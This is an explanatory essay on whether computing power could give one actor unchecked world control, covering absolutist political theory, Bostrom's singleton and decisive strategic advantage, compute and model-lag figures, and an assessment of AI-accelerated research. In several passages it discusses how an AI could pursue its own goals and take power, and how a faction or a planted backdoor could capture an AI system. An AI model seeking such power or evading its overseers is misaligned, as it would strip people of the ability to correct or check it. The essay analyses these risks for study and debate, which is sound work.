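# Computational Absolutism: Could Computing Power Give One Actor Unchecked Control?

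## The claim and the four premises it needs

Computational absolutism is the claim that some person, company or state will eventually have so much computing power that it can impose its will on the world, and nobody will be able to stop it or hold it to account. The name comes from a short essay, *A Philosophy of Computational Absolutism*, published on the personal website matt.sh on 25 December 2017. The page has no byline, but the author is almost certainly Matt Stancliff, a programmer who used to work on the database software Redis. He owns the site, and his CV there lists other posts from the same blog as his own.

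The name "computational absolutism" never caught on, and researchers who worry about AI and power use other terms. The similar-sounding "computational determinism" means something else. David M. Berry, a theorist of digital culture, uses it in *Computational Determinism* for the belief that the mathematics of computer science fixes how computers work in society. Few people know Stancliff's essay, but it bluntly states, in a page or two, a line of reasoning that people with far more influence now defend at length.

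### What Stancliff argued

Stancliff opens by predicting that those with the most computing power will "win everything forever". Markets, elections and the news developed around people who coordinate slowly, so he expects any organisation that brings global-scale computing into such a system to collect nearly all the rewards. In business, he points to Uber and the delivery apps, whose dispatching software was concentrating scattered employment in a few companies. He expects markets to end up with one firm holding 90 per cent and niche brands sharing the rest.

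His political example was Russian interference in the 2016 US election, which he said relied on paid human trolls and crude spam bots. He asked what would happen once someone automated the whole operation and tailored each lie to the reader's prejudices. His security example was WannaCry, the malicious program that locked computers around the world in May 2017. He imagined a successor with an expert hacker's knowledge and 5,000 ways of breaking in. He saw these as precursors to the "ultimate achievement", a general AI system that improves itself. In his view, the first organisation to build one would have more leverage over the world economy than anyone ever has.

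Stancliff is half joking, and he gives examples rather than evidence, with no source for the 90 per cent figure. In the most interesting passage, he argues against himself. He observes that technology companies with more than two billion users could threaten to cut an abusive government off from Google, Amazon and Apple, but did not. He admits that the belief that people who wield computers hold ultimate power "falls apart" when one looks at how ineptly the biggest computing companies handle politics.

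He attributed this to will, since having power is different from deciding to use it. He does not consider that a company that cut off its services to a government might face court orders, the seizure of its data centres and a revolt among its own staff. In that case its restraint would be a sign that it lacks the power. An outside observer would have trouble telling whether a company lacks the power or has chosen not to use it.

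### Compute and what AI can do with it

"Compute" usually means the amount of calculation an actor can run, which is limited by chips, data centres and electricity. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. During training, computers feed the model examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model also takes compute, so an actor with more chips can run more copies at once or let each copy work longer on a problem.

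AI capability, meaning what an actor's AI systems can do, depends on compute but also on algorithms, data and skilled people. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the shares. They took 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted an equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

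ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β · log(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score. The period term captures algorithmic advances shared across the field, the developer term captures a company's private know-how, and the remainder captures what is specific to one model. A tenfold increase in compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, enough to lift a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69. Compute accounted for roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the top-scoring models, but only about a third of the variation across all 809 models. The compute that the major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50.

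So Stancliff's equation of computing power with winning has some support at the very top, but much less below it. The estimate also counts only training compute, while Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from extra compute at the time of use. A bigger gap is that test scores are not the same as power over other people, and the equation does not connect the two.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models currently available. Many of their developers keep the weights secret and sell access. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter, and the developer cannot withdraw them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill. An AI agent is a system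 that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as creating files, using websites or handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human supervision. Agents would let an actor use a stock of chips as something like a workforce.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs when AI does AI research, so each generation of systems helps build a better one sooner. Stancliff's self-improving system would start one.

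### The argument in four premises

Stancliff never sets his reasoning out in steps. To get from "computers matter a great deal" to "someone will rule unchecked", he needs four things to be true:

1. Lead: one actor gets far ahead of all others in compute and in the AI capability that depends on it.
2. Conversion: the lead gives that actor control over its rivals, by wealth, force, persuasion or some mixture of them.
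3. No check: no law, institution, supplier or subordinate can block, reverse or punish what the actor does.
4. Durability: the position lasts.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If no actor gains a great lead, several will own comparable systems, each strong enough to resist the others, and the world will have several great powers, much as it does today. An actor that does pull far ahead but cannot turn that lead into control may become very rich and still be unable to dictate to a rival whose nuclear submarines would survive any first attack.

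The third premise can fail even if the first two hold. A state might dominate every other state while its own courts, legislature or army could still refuse its leader's orders or remove the leader. No one would then hold absolute power, though these checks might do little to protect foreigners.

The claim needs durability as a premise, even though Stancliff's closing definition mentions only power that is "unchecked, and with no oversight". If rivals can copy the winning system within a year and undo what its owner did, the owner's power was never unchecked. Stancliff asserts that this power would last "forever" but offers no argument for it.

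The possible checks in the third premise include the AI system itself. If it pursues its own goals, the AI, not its owner, gains power over the world. The claim therefore depends on solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, which Stancliff does not discuss.

A chain like this is weaker than its weakest link. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given that":

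P(claim) = P(lead) × P(conversion | lead) × P(no check | lead, conversion) × P(durability | the other three)

Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70 per cent chance, granted the steps before it, should give the whole claim about 24 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, the result is about 66 per cent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The conditions in the formula matter because the premises are linked. A superintelligence that gave one actor an enormous lead would probably also make conversion easier, and it might replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal would otherwise be a check. If the premises do support one another in this way, estimating each one on its own and multiplying will give too low a number.

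### Could, would or will

The claim has three versions of increasing strength. The weakest is that computational absolutism could happen, in that nothing we know of rules it out. A stronger version is that it would happen if AI became powerful enough, which leaves open whether AI ever will. The strongest is that it will happen.

The claims that computing power could, would, or will give one actor unchecked control need very different support. One coherent scenario is enough for "could". "Would" requires a reason why sufficiently strong AI would make all four premises true. "Will" also requires confidence that the technology is coming and that nobody will act in time to prevent the result. A treaty that capped everyone's compute, and held, would refute "will" but not "could" or "would".

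In his last definition, Stancliff asserts that "someone will eventually be computationally powerful enough", not merely that someone could be. He leaves open only who it will be, and hopes that "the good side gets there first". This is a form of technological determinism, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines in its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change.

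Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, make a similar distinction among people who expect AI to transform society. "Strong" believers hold that the transformation is inevitable, and "weak" believers that it is likely. They count the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge as a strong believer. In 1983 he declared a technological "singularity" certain, while conceding that nobody could yet predict how it would come about. They count the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a weak believer because he made the prospect depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, neither of which anyone can guarantee. As a caution, they cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

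The determinist has something better than trend lines, though, and that is competition. Vinge added it in 1993: with so much to gain from superintelligent machines, people would stop at nothing to be first. On this account nobody has to want the final outcome. Each contestant only has to fear what happens if it holds back. This seems to me*

rit* more weight than the curves do, but it does not get all the way to "will". The United States and the Soviet Union competed over missile defence and still signed a treaty in 1972 that limited it, which held for thirty years. *Why do we need social singularity?* makes the general objection, that AI scenarios of this type show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when one would expect conflict and human choice to alter the route.

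Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, quotes an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia telling senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. It also quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissing a pause in AI development because "I don't think it's going to happen". Berry suspects that talk of inevitability is self-interested, since it makes the wealth of a few technology companies look like a law of nature. That may be so, but the claim could serve those companies and still be true. Companies are also not alone in talking this way. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), determinism is common to camps that agree on little else, from the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects markets and technology to bring prosperity, to the Machine Intelligence Research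 Institute, which expects near-certain disaster unless governments halt the development of superintelligence.

### Who reasons this way now

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of current opinion along these lines in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, which sorts experts' published statements into three groups. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, and they want international agreements to limit AI risks.

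Their "dominance doctrine" is almost the same as Stancliff's argument. AI takes over AI research, after which any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. The leader uses its systems to develop new weapons and defences until it has a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The leader then shuts down all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and makes its position permanent. The doctrine therefore covers the premises of lead, conversion and durability.

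Amadori and colleagues are less sure what the doctrine implies about the third premise. A state that won the race might lose control of its own system, since an engineer could plant a backdoor in it. Whoever controlled the system could overthrow the government that paid for it, which might leave a handful of people in control instead of the state.

The other two doctrines each reject a different premise. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but expect humans to lose control of it, so no human actor would prevail. Those in the "replacement" camp expect AI to take over many jobs without letting one state or company prevail over all the others, which amounts to denying conversion. The categories overlap, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. The collected quotations show that prominent people hold the first doctrine, but not how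 many experts hold each one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that democracies can turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage".

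Most of these statements are weaker than Stancliff's. Aschenbrenner calls the result plausible if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, and Hendrycks and Amodei write "might" and "may". An exception is an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted without qualification that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. Those models now exist, and the lag that Casper and colleagues estimated for open-weight models in July 2026 was still only months.

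## What it means to hold unchecked power

Stancliff describes the end state as power that is "unchecked, and with no oversight". Jurists and philosophers defended something close to that for kings about four centuries ago. Historians later used the name "absolutism" for both the doctrine and the monarchies that claimed to follow it, above all the France of Louis XIV (reigned 1643–1715). The doctrine describes what it would mean for nobody to have the right to check a ruler. In practice, even such a king could get little done without other people's help.

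### Absolute kings

The jurist Jean Bodin, writing in 1576 during France's religious wars, defined sovereignty as absolute and perpetual power. By "absolute" he meant that the sovereign makes law for everyone without needing their consent and takes orders from nobody. Even the sovereign's own laws do not bind him, since Bodin thought that nobody can be under an obligation to himself. By "perpetual" he excluded anyone whose power ends on a fixed date. A Roman dictator was not sovereign, however much power he held, because he became a subject again when his term ended.

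Bodin's sovereign had to obey the laws of God and nature, keep contracts with subjects and respect the rules of succession. But according to the encyclopedia article *Sovereignty, Theory of*, he was also the sole judge of divine and natural law, could tax without consent in an emergency, and could drop a contract once he decided that the subject no longer benefited from it. A limit that only the ruler can apply is not a check, and neither is a company's promise to use its AI for everyone's benefit if the company alone decides what that requires.

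Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, argued that subjects can have no just complaint against their ruler. In his account, people agree with one another to let a ruler, or an assembly, act in their name. The ruler makes no promise to them and so cannot break one. Each subject counts as the author of whatever the ruler does, so a subject who accuses the ruler of injustice is accusing himself, and no subject may justly punish the ruler.

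Hobbes acknowledged the objection that people under unchecked power are at the mercy of the ruler's "lusts, and other irregular passions". He replied that civil war is far worse, and that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength comes from theirs. The second reply holds only while the ruler needs strong subjects.

Bodin and Hobbes were writing about rights, and their theories don't cover how much a king could get done. Nineteenth-century historians, most famously Alexis de Tocqueville, thought a king could do a great deal. They argued that Louis XIV drew the great nobles to Versailles, cut them off from their provinces and governed through intendants, commissioners he could dismiss. Julian Swann, in *Provincial Power and Absolute Monarchy*, describes how later historians challenged this account. Roger Mettam and Jeroen Duindam argued that the nobles came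 to court to win offices and pensions, and the lists of generals, governors and ambassadors show that they got them. Michel Antoine, who admired the system, found that the finance ministry handled too much business for even a dedicated king to control, so officials made decisions that supposedly came from the king's council.

By 2005, the revised view that Louis XIV ruled by collaborating with powerful elites had become orthodox. *The Absolutism of Louis XIV as Social Collaboration* (Beik, 2005) summarises this view, in which his government relied on compromise, negotiation and shared resources. Many officials owned their posts, having bought or inherited them. A book review in the journal *Historical Materialism* adds that the king could not take power back from these owners because he lacked a bureaucracy. The crown also relied on borrowing. When it could no longer borrow in 1788, Louis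 XVI had to summon the Estates General, an assembly that French kings had ruled without since 1614, and revolution followed within a year.

Some historians now call absolutism a myth, though others, such as Yves-Marie Bercé, still defend much of the older account. The myth view can go too far because, as Swann notes, Louis XIV did at times behave as an autocrat, and the Huguenots (France's Protestants) and the nuns of Port-Royal were among those who suffered for it. A ruler may therefore be practically unchecked towards one group while depending heavily on another, so anyone who calls someone's power "unchecked" should say over whom.

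### Power to, power over and domination

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes between despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is their capacity to carry out decisions throughout their territory. Louis XIV claimed a great deal of despotic power but had little infrastructural power by modern standards. A present-day democracy has much less despotic power but enough infrastructural power to find nearly every taxpayer. Computational absolutism would require both kinds of power on a world scale.

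A second distinction is between power to do things and power over people. Power to do things is the ability to bring about some result, such as curing a disease or landing a probe on Mars. Power over people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, or to settle what happens to them whatever they do. Computing first gives its owner power to do things. The conversion premise is the step from there to power over people, and it is easy to miss because English uses one word for both. A firm whose AI designed every new medicine would have enormous power to do things, yet a government could still tax it, regulate it or seize its patents.

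Mann also sorts power by its source. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and exchange, military power from organised lethal force, and political power from the state's authority to regulate a territory. Holders of one kind can often buy or seize another, but not reliably. For example, a billionaire may be able to pay for an election campaign but not to command soldiers.

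Hobbes argued that a sovereign needs all four kinds of power together. If he gives away the army, his courts cannot enforce their judgments. If he gives away the power to raise money, he cannot maintain the army, and if he lets others govern opinion, his subjects will eventually rebel. Someone who expects a lead in AI to bring absolute power therefore has to explain how it would yield all four kinds, or how one kind could become so great that the other three hardly mattered.

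The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the republican tradition in political theory, asks what is wrong with living under someone else's power even when that person behaves well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Having that capacity is enough, even if the agent never uses it. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still unfree, because the slave depends on the master's continuing goodwill. Conversely, a tax interferes with people but need not dominate them if they effectively control, through elections and courts, what the state may take.

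The master has capacity in the relevant sense because he can act when he likes, without first having to persuade a crowd. A large enough crowd of neighbours could rob any house in the street, but if bare physical possibility counted as capacity, everyone would dominate everyone else.

Unchecked power is the extreme case of domination. An actor has unchecked power over a group of people if it can interfere with them as it chooses and nothing can block, reverse or punish what it does. A landlord or a prison governor may come close within a small domain, but computational absolutism is unchecked power over everyone.

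### Hegemony, decisive advantage and singleton

Writers on international politics call a state a hegemon if it is strong enough to set the main rules that other states follow, partly by force and partly because those states find the arrangement tolerable. The other states keep their own governments and armies, and can defy the hegemon if they accept the consequences. The United States was a hegemon in 2006, but it could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb that year. A company or state that came to lead the world in AI might become only a hegemon, which would be a large change in world politics but would fall short of computational absolutism.

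The dominance doctrine predicts a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes as a capacity for "complete world domination", though its holder might never use it. Whether a technology gives someone this advantage depends on the competition. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

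It can also be hard to say who holds the advantage. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control whether and how it is built. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The US military controlled the technical experts, the government directed the military, and the government answered to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. How concentrated the power was depends heavily on whether one calls the holder of the bomb a general, a president or a nation.

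*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

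Bostrom's concept of a singleton includes a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone followed and helped to enforce. He also includes a singleton that arises because all advanced cultures come to share the same values. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Other writers use the word more narrowly. In *Paths to singleton*, Benjamin Hoffman uses it to mean that one superintelligent agent controls everything, which excludes the democratic versions.

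A singleton and a decisive advantage can each occur without the other. The world's states could merge by treaty into a singleton even if none of them had a decisive advantage, and an actor with a decisive advantage could decline to use it, as the United States may have done during its atomic monopoly. Bostrom thinks it is more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. A reader who expects that singleton to be a republic could agree with him and still reject computational absolutism.

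### Does willingness belong in the definition?

"Complete world domination" is too vague to test a particular weapon or plan against. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale instead says that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing to develop its own. The actor does not have to govern anyone at the start. Pimpale expects it to dominate its rivals eventually if it keeps improving while they stand still.

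In the reasoning that leads up to the test, Pimpale also requires the actor to stop all attacks by its rivals for good, but the final wording leaves this condition out. This is a gap in the argument, because a rival that can no longer invent anything new still has the missiles it already built. An actor could therefore pass the test while a nuclear power it had "halted" remained able to destroy its cities.

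Whether unchecked power requires the will to use it is more contentious. Bostrom separates having a decisive advantage from using it. Pimpale merges the two, arguing that a method an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage. His example is a biological weapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity and spare a chosen few who were immune. A terrorist group might accept that result, but a democracy would not, so the weapon would not give a democracy a decisive advantage.

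This view has some merit, because power over people often works by threat, and people don't obey a threat they don't believe. If every government knew that a president would never fire the country's missiles, those missiles would frighten nobody. But the president's power in this example depends on what other people believe about the president's will. A ruler who would never fire still gets obeyed if everyone wrongly thinks the ruler is ruthless.

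If the definition of power includes the will to use it, power also changes with the holder's intentions. A state could lose its decisive advantage when a gentle leader took office and regain it at the next election, without any change in its weapons. As in Pettit's example of the kind master, everyone else's safety would still depend on who held office, and that dependence is what people fear about unchecked power. On Pettit's account, an actor who could take over the world at will dominates everyone even before acting.

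Technology also affects how willing an actor is to use a decisive advantage. Bostrom lists several things that might restrain human holders of one. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of expanding tenfold, even though the expected amount of land is the same. People follow moral rules that forbid some acts whatever the gain, and they know that revolutions seldom produce what their leaders promised. Conquest also takes lives, uses up money and damages the conqueror's reputation. This last restraint weakens as the lead grows. Bostrom imagines a nation that could disarm all others by pressing a button, without hurting anyone and with almost no damage, and argues that it would be much more tempted to strike first. He adds that an artificial agent might have none of these scruples.

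Much of the dispute is resolved by separating two meanings of "political will". One is what the leader wants. The other is whether the legislature, the generals and the technicians would go along. If they would refuse, the leader lacks the ability to act, and their refusal is a check of the kind the third premise says will be missing. Only the leader's own preference is willingness in the strict sense, and it should stay out of the definition of unchecked power. Pimpale, however, wants to decide which routes to domination deserve study, and for that purpose it is reasonable to set aside the ones nobody would take.

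### Four invented cases

Each of these cases separates conditions that usually go together. The last column asks about unchecked power over the world's people.

| Case | Singleton? | Decisive advantage (Bostrom)? | Decisive advantage (Pimpale)? | Unchecked power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An actor who can destroy the world but not govern it | No | No | Only if it survives and keeps inventing | No |
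| A ruler who could do anything and interferes with nobody | Yes | Yes | Only if willing to stop challengers | Yes |
| An accountable world federation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A company divided into factions | No | Arguable | No | No |

Suppose a sect has made a virus that would kill nearly everyone. The sect cannot collect taxes or move borders, so it lacks the second of the powers that Bostrom's singleton must have. It also cannot dominate the world. The EA Forum entry suggests that this may be much harder than threatening to destroy the world, and may require safety from every present and future attack. The sect could try blackmail, but a threat to kill everyone, including its own members, is hard to make believable, and governments that did believe it would have good reason to raid the laboratory before the virus was released. If the members were immune and could carry on research after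 everyone else had died, they would meet Pimpale's test, although few people would be left for them to control. Since an actor could end civilisation without being able to rule it, evidence against computational absolutism is not evidence that AI is safe.

A world ruler who interferes with nobody is like Pettit's kind master on a larger scale. Bostrom defines a singleton by what the agency could do, and he describes a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in daily life because it only enforced certain background conditions. Sebastian Hagen, commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's book, suggested that such a machine's goal could be to let human development continue as normal and block only existential catastrophes.

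Under the EA Forum entry's definition of a singleton, humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent, so a world where everyone goes their own way may not qualify. A ruler who never interfered would also have to let somebody build a rival system, and would then stop being supreme. Even a restrained ruler must therefore be ready to act against challengers in order to last, which is enough to meet Pimpale's test. Everyone else lives at the ruler's discretion and, if the ruler is mortal, at that of an unknown successor.

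A federation of all countries, with an elected assembly, independent courts and the only army, would be a singleton, since Bostrom gave a democratic world republic as an example of one. It would also have a decisive advantage, because it could suppress any would-be rival. On the narrower test, Pimpale says that an enforceable treaty with a joint research centre, a "CERN for AI", would give a decisive advantage to the collective leadership of the countries in charge.

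Whether the federation's power is unchecked depends on how it is governed. If courts can annul what the assembly does and voters can remove its members, no person or office holds unchecked power. Hobbes would object that the power is just as absolute when an assembly has it, and an outvoted minority might agree with him. This objection can be answered only if the courts also protect the minority and the army obeys the courts. Every check on the federation would have to be internal, because it would lack the external checks that states face today. Bostrom points out that a badly run state can lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or be invaded, and that none of this can happen to a singleton because it has no neighbours.

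Finally, suppose a company's AI could disarm every army, but its board, founders, engineers and security staff each hold part of what it takes to give the order. Bostrom says that a singleton may contain many agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. But it needs some procedure for settling disputes at the top, and factions that can block one another have none. Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear whether such a company has a decisive advantage. He lists coordination problems among the things that might dissuade an organisation "with a decisive strategic advantage" from using it, and a page later writes of a "potentially decisive" one. The second phrase fits better, since a company that cannot agree on an order cannot yet dominate anybody.

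*Superintelligence* also explains why such a group might stay stuck. Suppose 100 people could seize power together, and 60 of them decide to shut out the other 40. Nothing then stops 35 of the 60 from shutting out the remaining 25, or 20 of the 35 from doing the same to the last 15. With bare majorities, the group would shrink from 100 to 51, 26, 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Anyone who sees this coming has a reason to defend the existing rules, because they are unlikely to be among the last two. The argument depends on a majority always being able to overpower a minority, so it would fail if one engineer held the only password. It also depends on the conspirators being separate people, and Bostrom notes that a single AI agent would have no internal majority to fear. A faction that could get the AI to obey it alone would also no longer need the others' consent.

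## Can one actor get far enough ahead?

The premise that one actor can get far enough ahead is the easiest of the four to check against current figures, because researchers count chips and test models. As of December 2026, no company or state is far ahead of all the others. People who expect one to pull away rely on a prediction about what will happen once AI does most AI research.

### Who has the compute

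A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held the most. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling.

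OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the leading model families, own very little hardware. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each developer uses, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
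|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The top two intervals overlap so much that either company may have led. OpenAI's computing power had grown roughly seventeenfold in two years but was still only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute. All five developers together probably used less than half.

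These figures are a year old, and OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But its rivals were also buying compute, and Anthropic and Google both rent capacity from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer.

### How far apart the models are

The best models are also close in performance. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the top Google and Anthropic models both scored 57 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). OpenAI had lost the lead by December, when the leading public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

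Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly the rest of the world follows. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

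Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag on cyber skills is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can train a model towards questions they have seen.

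All of these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves. An actor trying to dominate the world would use its best internal system, so its real lead over everyone else is probably longer than the published lags, by an amount outsiders can't measure.

Even so, the Chinese result fits poorly with Stancliff's argument. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the compute, yet their best open-weight model is only about three months behind. The newsletter Interconnects wrote of the earlier Kimi K3 that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". One reason may be that ownership figures leave out rented chips. Another is that reproducing a result takes fewer resources than getting it first, because the follower knows what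 works. This advantage helps a follower stay close to the leader but not overtake it.

### Why a lead of months might grow

The argument that one actor could still pull away starts with two companies on the same path, one three months behind the other. The leader's systems become good enough to do much of its AI research, so its progress speeds up. The follower reaches the same point three months later and speeds up as well. By then the leader has made far more progress than it used to make in three months, so its lead in capability has grown even though the follower is still three months behind.

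Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, makes this argument, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t, and the follower trails by a lag L, then:

gap = C(t) − C(t − L) ≈ pace of progress × L

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a three-month lead is 3.5 points (14 × 0.25). If progress were ten times faster and the follower were still three months behind, the lead would be 35 points, or two and a half years of progress at the old rate. For comparison, the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points.

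The example depends on the lag staying at three months while everything else goes ten times faster. If AI sped up copying as much as it sped up invention, the follower would need about nine days to catch up, and the gap would be 3.5 points again. If the follower lacked chips or some crucial idea, the lag would grow and the gap would exceed 35 points. The index measures performance on tests, so it's unclear how much power a 35-point lead would bring.

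### Is AI research already speeding up?

The best evidence on the first step of the argument comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

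METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

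METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life".

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore see evidence that progress sped up, but much less of the evidence on whether it will keep speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck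 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on this.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times rather than 1.9. That could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, in which case its lead in months would grow. Two other explanations METR offered are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the whole field is speeding up together, a three-month lead at twice the old pace equals 7 points on Epoch's scale, far short of 35.

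The assessment had a large effect on forecasters. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published new forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, a company with such AI would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

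The forecasts were mostly extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, while extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's result, gave February 2027. Less than three months before these forecasts, the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent. The group said METR's report was the biggest single reason it changed its mind, so the report's uncertainty carries over to the forecasts.

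Not everyone has moved as far. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records the researcher Ege Erdil giving about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent. Even if Kokotajlo is right about the date, one actor would not necessarily end up alone in front. Lifland and colleagues themselves think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights.

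### The older dispute about a runaway project

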